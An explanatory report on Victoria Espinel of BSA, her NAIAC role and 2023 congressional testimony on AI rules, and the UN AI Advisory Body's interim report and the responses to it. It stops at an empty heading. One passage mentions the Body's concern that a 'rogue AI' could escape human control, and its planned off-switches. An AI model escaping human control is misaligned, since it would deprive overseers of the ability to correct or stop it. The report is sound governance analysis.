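# Victoria Espinel and the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI

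## Who sat on the UN Body, and Espinel's actual post

The UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Body) was a group of 39 people who advised the United Nations on the international governance of AI for a year from October 2023. Victoria Espinel, the chief executive of the Business Software Alliance (BSA), was not a member. She sat instead on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the US president, and chaired its international working group.

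Espinel does not appear on four UN lists of the Body's members. The UN issued the first, the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), on 26 October 2023, when Secretary-General António Guterres announced the Body. The second is the web page of members' biographies, the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. The other two are the members' annex to the interim report of December 2023, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), and Annex A of the final report of September 2024, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). All four lists have the same 39 names, which makes a late appointment or a replacement very unlikely. Her official biography, BSA's *Victoria A. Espinel*, also mentions no seat on a UN body, although it covers similar roles, including NAIAC, a presidential advisory committee on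 trade and a World Economic Forum group that she chaired.

Espinel is a lawyer who came to the software industry from government. In the Bush administration, she was the first chief US trade negotiator for intellectual property and innovation, and according to BSA she led negotiations with more than 70 countries. The Senate later confirmed her as the first White House "IP czar", advising President Obama on intellectual property. She was already running BSA when she joined NAIAC in April 2022.

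BSA is the trade association of the enterprise software industry, which sells to businesses and public bodies rather than directly to consumers. Its members' products include cloud storage, customer databases, human resources programs, identity management and security tools. BSA (2024), a filing to an Australian parliamentary inquiry, named 48 members, including Adobe, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce and SAP, as well as OpenAI and Cohere, which are best known for building large language models. The association lobbies governments in more than 20 markets. When Espinel comments publicly on AI rules, she is therefore usually speaking as the industry's chief advocate, a different role from the one the UN gave its 39 experts.

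### How the UN formed the Body

In 2020, Guterres proposed a "multi-stakeholder" advisory body on AI, meaning one that would include companies, academics and civil society as well as governments. The proposal was part of his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, a UN plan for joint work on digital technology. The UN formed the Body three years later, by which time Guterres was warning that malicious uses of AI could weaken social cohesion and threaten democracy. The launch announcement, the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General launches AI Advisory Body on risks, opportunities, and international governance* (2023), listed three immediate tasks: building a scientific consensus on risks, helping to use AI for the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's shared development targets) and strengthening cooperation between countries on AI governance.

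Under its terms of reference, the Body had to submit two reports to the UN. The first, due by 31 December 2023, was to analyse the options for international governance. The second, due by 31 August 2024, could include detailed recommendations for a new international AI agency. The Body could not make rules. In the *TIME* report *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do*, Henshall (2023) expected it to have little power of its own but thought its advice could determine the form of such an agency.

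The terms of reference also required the Body to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives" in the governance of AI. With that wording, the UN accepted before the first meeting that companies have some governing role of their own. Donors funded the work from outside the regular UN budget, and a small secretariat in the office of Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, supported it.

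The group grew during the planning. An early United Nations web page, *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, allowed for up to 32 experts. The terms of reference provide for 38 members and a secretary, which matches the 39 people on the October 2023 list. The secretary was presumably Gill, the only person listed without a country.

Formally, Guterres chose the members from nominations by member states and responses to a public call. The call, the United Nations' *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, allowed people to nominate themselves. In practice, according to a senior UN official whose briefing Henshall reported, Gill's office made the selection with input from other UN organisations such as UNESCO.

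The UN has published two figures for the number of candidates. *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* reports "over 2,000 nominations". *Governing AI for Humanity*, a set of draft slides on the Body's work, gives more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. Both figures could be correct, since two governments can nominate the same person. By either figure, the Body had room for roughly one candidate in fifty.

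The 39 members came from 33 countries. The largest group, about fifteen, worked at universities or research institutes. Serving ministers and officials came from countries including the United Arab Emirates, Spain, Germany, Brazil, Singapore and Kenya. Other members included Nighat Dad, a digital rights campaigner from Pakistan, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who lectures in Rome. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google.

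Members first met online on 27 October 2023 and then in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore. Between those meetings they divided into five working groups. One of these dealt with interoperability, meaning how far the same compliance work satisfies the AI rules of several countries. The Body's term was twelve months, which the Secretary-General could extend. Its final report came out on 19 September 2024, nearly three weeks after the deadline in the terms of reference and just before the UN's Summit of the Future.

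### Members from technology companies

Five of the 39 members worked for technology companies when Guterres announced the Body. The table lists their posts and countries, as the UN gave them in October 2023, and compares their employers with BSA's member list of May 2024.

| Member | Post in October 2023 | Country on the UN list | Employer in BSA, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Manyika (co-chair) | Senior vice president, Google-Alphabet | Zimbabwe | No |
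| Natasha Crampton | Chief responsible AI officer, Microsoft | New Zealand | Yes |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer, OpenAI | Albania | Yes |
| Hiroaki Kitano | Chief technology officer, Sony Group | Japan | No |
| Nazneen Rajani | Lead researcher, Hugging Face | India | No |

Rajani changed jobs during or after the Body's term. The United Nations members page lists her as the founder and chief executive of another AI company, Collinear AI.

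The country column is a little misleading, because the American AI industry had more members on the body than it suggests. The three people listed under the United States were the political scientist Ian Bremmer, the foundation president Vilas Dhar and the scholar Alondra Nelson, none of whom worked for a technology company. The executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were listed under Zimbabwe, New Zealand and Albania.

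Murati and Kitano ran technology for their companies. Crampton, a lawyer by training, led the Microsoft office that sets the company's internal rules for AI and takes part in debates about new laws and standards. Of the five, her day job was the closest to BSA's work.

Microsoft and OpenAI were thus both BSA members and employers of people on the Body, but this does not show that BSA had a voice in the Body's work. No one on the Body held a post at BSA. The final report states that all members, including Crampton and Murati, served "in their personal capacity, not as representatives of their respective organizations". It also describes the text as a majority consensus, which no member had to endorse in every point and which did not imply endorsement by any member's employer. A sentence in the report that suits Microsoft is not evidence of the company's influence.

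Such a rule may not be enough. At a briefing the day before the launch, a UN official was asked about possible conflicts of interest among the members. As Henshall reported it, the question was about members in general and did not single out those from companies. The official answered that "impartiality will come about organically" once people with various interests sat down together.

This defence is hard to reconcile with the personal-capacity rule, under which members do not represent their employers. The official assumed that members would bring their interests with them, and trusted a Kenyan government adviser or a Pakistani campaigner to offset an executive from Google. That argument has some force, because five people out of 39 could not form a majority by themselves. But one of the five was co-chair, and a chair usually has more influence than an ordinary member. The terms of reference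 contain no rule on declaring interests or stepping aside from a discussion. The Body set a stricter standard for others when it wrote in its interim report that international governance efforts must win public trust, "including by preventing conflicts of interest".

Members with company experience also didn't all take the same public position. On the day the final report appeared, *Fortune* ran an opinion piece by Rajani under a headline about Big Tech and rich nations "hijacking" AI development. Editors often write headlines, so the wording may not be Rajani's, but it would be an unlikely message from an industry delegation.

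### NAIAC and its links to the Body

Congress provided for NAIAC in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and the U.S. Department of Commerce appointed the first 27 members in April 2022. Nyczepir (2022) reported in *Commerce Appoints 27 Experts to National AI Advisory Committee* that members of the public had nominated the candidates for three-year terms. At the first meeting, in May 2022, Espinel took charge of a working group on leadership in trustworthy AI, according to the trade publication MeriTalk; the international working group came later.

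NAIAC members also served as individuals. One of them explained this at Brookings (2023), a Washington think tank, and added that each member worked for an organisation in the field. In ordinary speech, people tend to blur the distinction between serving as an individual and representing an employer. When BSA (2022) announced Espinel's appointment, she said she was thrilled to serve alongside "representatives from IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, and Workday", all companies that BSA represents.

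BSA and its member companies were much better represented on the American committee than on the UN one. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists 23 members. Besides Espinel, four of them worked for BSA member companies: Paula Goldman of Salesforce, Ashley Llorens of Microsoft Research, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services. That makes five of 23, compared with two of 39 on the UN Body.

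Manyika is the only person on both lists. He co-chaired the Body while he was vice chair of NAIAC, the US committee where he and Espinel were colleagues. Nelson had a looser connection to NAIAC. She attended its launch in 2022 for the White House and joined the Body the following year.

The two groups also had official contact. NAIAC met at the Commerce Department in Washington on 2 May 2024, and its *Final Meeting Agenda* (2024) set aside an hour for Manyika, Nelson and Gill to present the Body's interim report and discuss its remaining work. The UN listed the session among 47 consultation engagements between January and May 2024. The list also includes engagements in Davos and Riyadh and a visit to Silicon Valley, but it does not name BSA. NAIAC's *Meeting Agenda* (2024) for 10 October in San Diego lists a second briefing, by Nelson alone, on the final report.

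The two agendas do not list Espinel or record who attended, so they do not establish that she heard the briefings or spoke at them. If she spoke, only her remarks in May could have affected the Body's conclusions, because the final report had already been public for three weeks by the October session.

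## Espinel's views on international AI rules since 2022

Espinel set out most of her views on AI rules between July and October 2023. She wanted countries to adopt similar laws, and she wanted the United States to pass one quickly so that it could influence the others. Those laws would make companies examine the risks of any AI system that decides who gets a job, a loan or a home. She spoke for BSA throughout. She noted in a footnote to each of her two congressional testimonies that autumn that she was a member of NAIAC but was testifying as BSA's chief executive.

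### Five statements in 2023

The first was a BBC News interview on 22 July. In the extract that BSA (2023) published, Espinel said there was "a limited window of opportunity" for a "globally harmonized approach" to AI and urged the US, the UK and other governments to work on it together as quickly as possible. Harmonisation is more ambitious than interoperability because it requires countries to have much the same laws. She did not suggest in the extract where governments should negotiate or whose rules they should start from.

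In *America leads the world in AI*, an opinion article for *Fortune* on 11 September 2023, Espinel warned that time was running out for the US to influence the global debate on regulation. She expected the EU to finish its AI Act by the end of the year, Japan was leading work on common standards in the G7, and the UK was about to host a summit. EU negotiators reached a deal that December, although the Act became law only in 2024. Congress passed no equivalent in that time. Espinel argued that lawmakers could set basic rules for the risks that were already clear without waiting to understand the rest. She was responding to some American leaders who had suggested that AI was too complex for Congress ever to regulate well.

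The July interview and the September article are in some tension, because harmonisation requires governments to compromise, while a country that leads expects others to follow it. Espinel treated harmonisation and leadership as compatible. In *Testimony of Victoria Espinel* (2023), her written statement to a Senate subcommittee on 12 September, she argued that the US would have a stronger voice in international talks once it had a law of its own. She supported American participation in four forums: the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, the Global Partnership on AI, the OECD and the G7's Hiroshima project on AI. She did not mention the UN, which launched the Body six weeks later.

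Espinel told the senators that Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Korea, Singapore and Thailand were examining how to regulate AI, and her footnotes cite BSA filings on AI or related policies in five of them. BSA was therefore already promoting its ideas in individual countries while Espinel, its chief executive, called for a common approach.

On 16 October the *Financial Times* printed a letter from Espinel about the industry's record. It is the most openly promotional of the five statements. In the summary and extract that BSA published as *BSA's Victoria Espinel Letter to the Editor* (2023), she again called for laws requiring companies to reduce risk at every step of an AI system's development, and said that enterprise technology companies would enter the coming debates "with serious and demonstrated experience".

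Two days later she testified before a House subcommittee. The hearing page, House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Safeguarding Data and Innovation* (2023), lists Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Jon Leibowitz, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), among the other witnesses. In her written statement, also titled *Testimony of Victoria Espinel* (2023), Espinel asked for a federal privacy law as well as an AI law. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the discussion kept returning to the need for a privacy law before Congress could write meaningful AI rules.

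### How her proposed rules would work

Espinel asked Congress to require companies to run a risk management programme for their AI systems, carry out an annual impact assessment for each high-risk use, and certify publicly that they had done both.

Espinel preferred risk management programmes to a fixed list of technical requirements, which she thought would soon go out of date. A risk management programme is a standing set of policies, staff and procedures for finding problems while a system is being built and used. Companies could base theirs on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.

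Espinel defines high-risk use narrowly and fairly precisely, as AI systems that determine a person's eligibility for housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare, insurance or access to physical places open to the public. She left out everyday functions such as organising files, suggesting fonts or filling in forms for a person to check later. The definition's scope depends on how "determine" is read. A program that rejects job applicants by itself is clearly covered, but one that ranks them for a recruiter might not be, and a seller could describe many products as helping a person decide.

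The list also leaves out some uses that other experts consider high-stakes. Ramayya Krishnan, a Carnegie Mellon dean and fellow NAIAC member, testified beside Espinel in September. According to the U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-600*, he gave autonomous vehicles, healthcare, recruiting and criminal justice as examples of high-stakes applications. Of these four, Espinel's seven areas include only healthcare and recruiting.

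Espinel said an impact assessment identifies a system's risks, estimates how much harm they could do and records what the company did to reduce them. One of her examples was an algorithm that American hospitals used to find patients who needed urgent care. The designers could not measure medical need directly, so they had the system predict it from past spending on each patient. Less had been spent on Black patients, who had historically had less access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than white patients who were just as sick. A good assessment would examine whether spending was a sound stand-in for need before any hospital bought the system. Espinel said bias can also enter at three later stages: when training data is chosen, when it is labelled and when the system is used in conditions that differ from those of the tests.

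The work would fall on both developers, which build AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Espinel's example of a deployer was a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. The developer can describe the training data but generally cannot see what customers do with the product. The deployer knows how its staff supervise the system and whether people complain about it. In September Espinel spoke of impact assessments for both. In October she separated the tasks more clearly, asking for "design evaluations" by developers and impact assessments by deployers. The FTC could examine either document during an investigation.

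BSA's members already knew about impact assessments. BSA had spent a year working with them on a guide to the subject, which it published in 2021. Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia already required similar assessments for some uses of personal data, as did the EU's data protection law.

### A hypothetical hiring tool in three countries

In her article and testimonies, Espinel gave mainly political and economic reasons for acting early. She argued that trusted rules would encourage businesses to adopt AI and that early legislation would give the US more influence abroad. Software companies also have a practical reason to want countries' rules to match.

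Suppose a company sells a tool that rejects or shortlists job applicants, and it has 20 customers in each of three countries. Country A has a law like the one Espinel proposed, which requires one document from the developer and another from each employer. Country B puts the whole duty on the developer and requires an outside auditor to approve the tool before sale. Country C puts the whole duty on the employers and has its own official form.

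In country B, the developer must report on how 20 employers use the tool, although it cannot observe that use. In country C, the employers must describe training data they have never seen, so they ask the developer to fill in that part of the form. The developer therefore writes three separate files on the same product. If each file takes 300 hours, and testing the tool for bias on local applicants takes another 50 hours per country, the total is 1,050 hours. If all three countries accepted the same file, the developer would need 300 hours for the file and 150 for the local tests, or 450 in all.

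Matching rules mostly save developers from repeating paperwork, and the local tests should remain. Espinel warned the Senate that a system designed and tested for one country may perform badly in another with "radically different demographics". The 60 employers would also still have to assess their own use of the tool, because a hospital and a supermarket may use it differently.

The saving does not depend on how strict the shared rules are. All three countries could adopt country B's requirement for an outside auditor, and the developer would still write one file instead of three. It is therefore possible to argue for matching rules without arguing for light ones, although a trade association is likely to want both.

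### NAIAC's advice on international policy

NAIAC was advising the White House on the same questions in this period, though it is easy to overstate Espinel's part in that advice. The committee's *Year 1 Report*, published in May 2023, lists international cooperation as one of its four themes, with four objectives and five recommended actions.

The action closest to Espinel's position was to "internationalize" NIST's risk framework through official translations, workshops and technical help for foreign governments. NAIAC hoped the framework would become a common language for AI risk, as it thought NIST's earlier framework had for cybersecurity. It also said openly that companies from the US and "like-minded democracies" would benefit commercially, because they would find it easier to comply with future AI rules in important markets.

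The committee also wanted the US to deepen its alliances, and suggested an international accord or AI summits, particularly for the Global South and the Asia-Pacific region. The other three actions were a coalition on AI for climate work, full funding for the State Department's new technology offices and a Multilateral AI Research Institute. The institute would have a physical centre in the US and founding members such as Canada, Japan and the UK, and NAIAC asked Congress for at least $60 million over five years to run it. The committee listed the Global Partnership on AI, the OECD, the Quad (the US, Australia, India and Japan) and the G7 as international efforts for the US to support. Espinel later recommended many of the same forums to the Senate.

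That overlap is weak evidence of her influence, because she was still leading the trustworthy AI group at the time. In her signed comment in the report, she praised NIST's framework and called for more companies to adopt it, but did not discuss international policy. Her role changed in June 2023, when the committee reorganised its groups. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report* (2023) lists a group called "International Arena", presumably the international group that Espinel chaired.

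Two months later NAIAC issued a memo titled "International Emerging Economies". NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), an archive list of the committee's work, includes 19 recommendations, and this is the only one whose title refers to international matters. Its subject and date suggest it came from Espinel's group, but NIST attributes it only to the committee.

By May 2024 the committee had taken a more national tone. In its second-year report, NAIAC wrote that strong leadership was needed to ensure that AI technology, rules and standards "reflect our American values". In a separate account of its impact, NAIAC (2024) listed the development of a strong international framework for managing AI's risks and using its benefits. The whole committee made both statements.

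The same is true of its two-sentence statement on existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), published in October, held that arguments about this danger should not distract from "existing risks of AI" or crowd out discussion of AI's benefits. The committee did not deny the danger. Its first-year report had recommended research on new kinds of harm from automation, "including existential risks", and NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), also from October, described the potential dangers of unchecked development as "vast".

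Some people wanted the committee to give such dangers more weight. In a comment to NAIAC dated 18 October, the day Espinel addressed the House, Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks from future systems, asked for action within months (Larsen 2023). Espinel's priorities were closer to the committee's. She urged Congress to deal with the risks "that exist today", and all seven of her high-risk areas concern decisions about individuals. An AI system that helped someone attack a power grid would fall outside them, although she said that AI should never facilitate cyberattacks or create physical harm. The similarity does not show that she drafted the committee's statement, in which NAIAC named no individual member.

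### From risk rules to adoption

BSA's list of Espinel's testimony, articles and interviews ends in October 2023, so the main evidence of her later views is the association's campaigns. These have increasingly emphasized adoption, meaning the use of AI by ordinary businesses and public bodies. In June 2025 Espinel issued a statement on the G7's plan for AI adoption, and in February 2026 BSA brought a "Global Enterprise AI Adoption Agenda" to the AI summit in India.

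Espinel was already making the case for adoption in almost everything she wrote in 2023, although the names suggest a change of direction since that year, when her main demand was for laws on high-risk uses. In May, she wrote in her comment in the NAIAC report that the success of AI products would depend on public trust. In September, she told *Fortune*'s readers that the countries that were best at encouraging "responsible and broad-based AI adoption" would have the greatest economic and job growth. She repeated the point to the Senate and, in slightly different words, to the House.

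In 2023 Espinel argued that laws would build trust in AI, that trust would lead to adoption, and that adoption would lead to growth. By 2026 BSA was campaigning under the name of adoption. This change of emphasis suited governments more interested in growth than in new restrictions, but it does not establish that Espinel had stopped arguing for laws. The clearest sign of that would be an adoption agenda that opposed compulsory impact assessments or no longer asked for them.

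### The objection from commercial interest

An obvious objection to Espinel's proposals is that a trade association will recommend rules that suit its members. The journalist Sage Lazzaro raised a general version of this worry in *Fortune* eight days after Espinel's article appeared there. Lazzaro's article, *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to 'stifle innovation'* (2023), was aimed, as its title indicates, at companies that warn against regulation. Her criticism is harder to apply to Espinel, who was asking for regulation.

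Still, the rules she asked for would have suited BSA's members. They had helped write the association's guide to impact assessments, so they would have had a head start on competitors new to the work. The division of duties could also protect them. When Espinel discussed a House privacy bill that banned discriminatory uses of data, she supported the aim of its civil rights provision but asked the committee not to apply it to service providers, the companies that process data for other businesses, as many BSA members do.

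Her reason was that a service provider could become responsible for a customer's discriminatory decision without being able to know what data the customer had used. Contracts and technical safeguards often prevent providers from looking at customers' data, and a law written as if providers could see it might lead them to start looking, which would reduce privacy. This argument is good for a company that only stores or processes records, but less convincing for one that designed the model behind the decision, since the bias may come from the design. Espinel's developer evaluations would partly address that problem, but an evaluation protects a rejected applicant less than a right to hold the developer responsible would.

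In her defence, she asked for duties that would bind her own members. One member, Workday, sells human resources software, and employment is one of her seven areas. She told the Senate that voluntary guides such as BSA's were "not enough". On privacy, she supported enforcement by state attorneys general and new powers for the FTC to fine companies for a first violation. An association that only wanted to avoid regulation would have had little reason to support these measures.

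The most serious weakness of Espinel's plan is that it has no independent check. A company assesses its own system and certifies its own compliance, and the FTC sees the documents only if it investigates. At the same Senate hearing, Krishnan proposed that companies document their training data in a standard form that a trusted third party could verify, much as auditors check financial statements. Four other NAIAC members, Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale, went further in a joint comment in the committee's first-year report. They wanted the US to put civil and human rights ahead of "corporate concerns" and called for public interest audits and impact assessments that include ways to compensate or otherwise help people who are harmed. Their comment was about AI companies in general and did not mention BSA.

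Espinel's best argument is that each company should report on what it is able to know. That explains why a developer and a deployer should write separate documents, but not why an outsider shouldn't check both.

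## The interim report of December 2023 and the responses to it

The Body published its interim report on 21 December 2023, two months after Espinel testified to the House. It argued that the world had a "global governance deficit" in AI. In many countries, it wrote, AI governance can amount to "self-policing" by the organisations that build and use the systems. Even if they all act in good faith, it thought, this does not encourage them to take a long view of risk or include a wide range of people. This part of its case recalls the main weakness of Espinel's plan.

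The Body also said that a few companies in even fewer countries develop AI and collect most of the rewards, while many communities, particularly in the Global South, have had little part in discussions of the rules. It found that the existing rules did not fit together. It compared nine initiatives, including the EU's AI Act, China's measures on AI services, a US executive order and the G7 project that Espinel had urged Congress to support. All nine used much the same language about fairness and transparency, but they did not agree on how to put it into practice or even on what counts as AI.

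The interim report proposed a larger role for the UN, the one forum to which nearly every country belongs. This broad membership is a good argument for the UN's legitimacy but a weaker one for its power, because a global rule would achieve little if the few countries with leading AI companies ignored it.

### Functions before institutions

The Body took what it called a "form follows function" approach, agreeing first on the tasks of international governance and then on who should do them, so it did not propose a particular institution. It had looked at eleven existing organisations, among them the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and decided that AI had too many uses and interested parties for an exact copy of any of them. The approach was also politically convenient, because a government that would reject a new UN agency might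 still agree that someone should track the risks of AI.

The Body did not entirely keep to this approach. It wrote that existing institutions were not enough and that "a new organizational structure" should take on new coordinating and supervisory functions. Critics who objected to a new UN body were therefore responding to what the report said.

Five principles were to guide whatever governments built:

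1. Everyone should benefit from AI governance and have a part in it, with help for countries and groups that others have excluded.
2. Governance should serve the public interest.
3. Rules for AI should develop together with rules for data, and governments should encourage shared public datasets.
4. Governance should be universal and work through a network of institutions, with companies, academics and civil society taking part alongside governments.
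5. It should rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and other international commitments, such as the Sustainable Development Goals.

Few governments would publicly oppose most of these principles. The second matters most to companies because the Body added that self-regulation alone could not protect the public interest.

The Body then listed seven functions, divided them into 15 smaller tasks, and estimated how long each would take to establish. The table lists the estimates by function.

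| Function | In plain terms | Estimated time to establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess regularly where AI is heading and what it may do | 6–12 months |
| 2 | Make countries' rules work together and tie them to international norms | 6–12 months for meetings and coordination, 12–24 for aligning policies |
| 3 | Develop common standards for safety and risk management | 12–24 months |
| 4 | Help countries develop and use AI for economic and social benefit | 12–24 months |
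| 5 | Cooperate on talent, computing power, data and open models | 12–24 months |
| 6 | Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses | More than 36 months |
| 7 | Secure compliance and accountability based on norms | 24–36 months to negotiate norms, more than 36 to verify compliance |

The Body gave no starting dates, but the estimates imply that expert assessments and regular meetings between governments would come first, followed by shared resources and standards, then negotiated norms, and finally enforcement. For the first function, the Body had in mind an expert panel like the IPCC that might report every six months. It would also grade AI models on a scale from "untenable" to low or no risk.

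The drawback of this order is that the capacity to respond to an emergency, which was to include "off-switches", was among the last things the Body expected to exist. If work had begun in January 2024, that capacity would not have been ready before 2027. The Body had warned that AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and it could not rule out a "rogue AI" escaping human control. The likely reason for the order is that governments can appoint a panel of scientists much more easily than they can agree on who may switch off another country's AI system.

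Function 2 was the closest to Espinel's concerns. Under it, the Body suggested making national rules interoperable and spreading good practices, such as human rights impact assessments by public and private developers. It thought spreading these practices might need an international agreement. Espinel also wanted impact assessments, but for a defined list of high-risk uses.

### "Based on norms" or "binding norms"

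Function 7 is officially titled "Compliance and accountability based on norms" in both the report's table of contents and the section heading. Two civil society groups, Global Partners Digital and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, also used this title in a joint paper (GPD and ECNL, 2024).

The version of function 7 with "binding" probably comes from the UN's own publicity. In its launch-day press release, the UN AI Advisory Body (2023) listed "developing binding accountability norms" among the functions. The Body was more cautious in the report's text under function 7, where it wrote that it could not rule out a need for legally binding norms and enforcement at the global level, but that non-binding norms might also work, alone or combined with binding ones. The corresponding task in its timetable begins with assessing whether any new framework is necessary.

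The difference matters to companies because a non-binding norm is essentially advice. A company may follow it to please customers or protect its reputation, as many do with NIST's risk framework, but faces no penalty for ignoring it. A binding global norm would normally be a treaty between governments, which would then have to pass laws that companies must obey.

If the norm in the earlier hiring-tool example were a voluntary test for bias, the seller could skip it in every country that had not made it law. Under a treaty, each country that joined would have to require the test. The seller would have more duties, but they would vary less between countries. A company that cares most about consistent rules therefore has some reason to prefer a treaty, while one that wants as few rules as possible has strong reason to fear one.

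Despite the softer title, the Body called for "binding norms enforced by member states" under its second principle. It left open whether there should also be binding rules and enforcement above the national level, and the press release did not clearly distinguish between the two.

### The industry submissions

The UN invited comments through an online form until 31 March 2024. A comment under *Have your say on the future of AI regulation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that the UN had extended the deadline. According to the United Nations draft slides, there were also more than 50 consultations with over 2,000 stakeholders, as well as 18 "deep dives" on particular subjects.

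BSA's list of its AI policy filings from 2022 to 2026 has no entry identified as a submission to the Body, although a few entries, including one dated 1 February 2024, have no title. Other trade associations responded, but not on Espinel's behalf.

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), an American trade body, and WITSA, an international alliance of technology industry associations, raised the most specific objections in a joint submission. In its summary of the submission, WITSA (2024) supported international dialogue and voluntary programmes to widen access to AI and build skills, which covers much of functions 4 and 5. The two associations opposed UN technical standards, compulsory access to technology and a new supervisory body.

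On standards, the subject of function 3, CTA and WITSA argued that national and regional work had already begun and that the UN should not act "in haste" before it understood the results. The Body knew about that work but had concluded that separate efforts were producing competing frameworks and gaps between them. CTA and WITSA proposed that the UN instead open an inquiry into the progress and standards so far. This is similar to function 1, under which experts would publish a review of the world's AI policies at least every six months.

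CTA and WITSA also objected to any rule that would force companies to make their models public or disclose trade secrets, which they said would undermine innovation. The interim report contains no such rule, so the objection did not apply to the draft, though they may have been trying to keep a mandate out of the final report. The Body wanted "arrangements with companies" to give researchers information, incentives for companies to share their tools, and enforcement schemes that respected commercial secrets.

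CTA and WITSA objected to a new supervisory body. They said that one overlapping with national authorities would raise compliance costs without achieving the UN's aims, and that regulating the development and use of AI was "well beyond the UN's international role". The effect on costs would depend on what the new body did. It could save companies money if it only helped governments align their rules, but it would add to their costs if it repeated inspections by national regulators. Neither side could settle the point because the Advisory Body had postponed the choice of institution.

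ACT | The App Association (2024), which represents small software companies, was much less specific. It used about 800 of the 3,000 characters the form allowed for the seven functions. It wanted international governance to support "flexible, risk-based, outcome-focused, and cost-effective" approaches by individual countries, with the UN as a forum for sharing experience. This supports the part of function 2 in which governments learn from each other. The association neither endorsed nor rejected any function by name, and it repeatedly referred the Body to its own policy recommendations. Its emphasis on countries tailoring their own approaches still implies a modest role for the UN.

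The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American trade group, responded most favorably of the three. CCIA (2024) called the Body's work a "key opportunity" in a statement on its filing, saying it could bring UN member states together on building AI skills and on models of governance. Those aims fit functions 2, 4 and 5. The statement did not oppose any of the functions, but its request for "flexible approaches" that support innovation is in some tension with the binding norms in the second principle. USCIB, another business group, likewise asked for a risk-based approach and stressed AI's potential to reduce economic and social inequality.

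### Where civil society agreed and disagreed

Two civil society organisations wanted much firmer duties for companies. AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, found the list of functions "shockingly under-ambitious". It complained in *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype* (2024) that six of the seven consisted only of observation, voluntary rules and self-regulation. This slightly understates function 6, which included emergency powers, but the timetable supports the general criticism, since everything with real force was at least two years away.

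AlgorithmWatch accepted that a binding global treaty might not be feasible at a time of growing conflict between countries. It wanted the Body to study existing laws and show other countries how to adopt similar ones. The Body had written only that a regional AI treaty was "underway", although both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention were nearly complete. If many countries copied the same strict law, companies would get matching rules without a treaty, but not the flexible rules that the trade associations wanted.

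The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a civil society network that works on digital rights, sent its response in May 2024. It wanted companies and governments to answer for any harm caused by the technology they develop, and it wanted function 7 to focus on accountability rather than on promoting AI. It also argued that some risks are unacceptable no matter what a developer does to reduce them, so governance should include the power to halt development beyond a threshold set in advance. The Body had asked in the consultation what should trigger such a "red line". APC did not say where the threshold should be or who would enforce it.

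That omission matters because APC, like CTA and WITSA, was wary of a new institution. It agreed that a dedicated UN organ could be useful, but it worried about bureaucracy and tight budgets and suggested that existing bodies might take over some of the work. CTA and WITSA feared higher compliance costs, while APC thought another layer would scatter resources and create legal uncertainty before the UN had dealt with the poor funding and weak political support of its existing bodies. APC's strongest demand, halting a company's research, would take more authority than most UN bodies have, so it is hard to reconcile with APC's preference for existing bodies.

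The two groups disagreed about how the report balanced risks and benefits. APC applauded the balance, while AlgorithmWatch called it a "false balance", arguing that a violation of someone's rights cannot simply be offset by a gain in efficiency elsewhere. AlgorithmWatch especially scorned the report's example of AI contributing to climate action by helping with disaster relief, given how much energy and water AI consumes. Industry was closer to APC. ACT | The App Association, for instance, agreed that dealing with the risks was essential to obtaining the benefits, and cited fraud detection and tools for people with disabilities as existing benefits.

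AlgorithmWatch also objected to the report's "existential threat" rhetoric, which it thought drew attention away from people AI was already harming. NAIAC had expressed a similar worry the previous October. The Body, however, gave existential threats little space and noted that experts disagreed about how to assess them.

The sharpest disagreement with industry was over who should govern. The Body gave international organisations, governments and the private sector "primary responsibility" for the seven functions, with civil society providing evidence and holding the others to account. AlgorithmWatch rejected the inclusion of companies. It said that exchanges with them could be helpful, but that introducing governance measures was not their job in a state under the rule of law. Commenting later on the UN's plans for a scientific panel on AI, CCIA (2025) called the Body a "useful blueprint"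 but wanted the panel to include experts in "pro-innovation approaches". A year later, in a submission on the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, CCIA (2026) asked for industry and others to take part "on equal footing with governments".

Companies know things about their systems that governments need to learn, which is a good reason to include them in the discussions. This does not mean they should have an equal say in the rules, since the rules would apply to them.

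## The final report of September 2024 and what governments adopted

In its final report, which the United Nations published on 19 September 2024, the Body addressed which institutions should do the work, a question it had postponed in the interim report. It recommended seven fairly modest institutions and decided against an international AI agency. By August 2026, governments had set up two of the seven, a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, and the United States had objected to both.

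### Who was missing from the existing agreements

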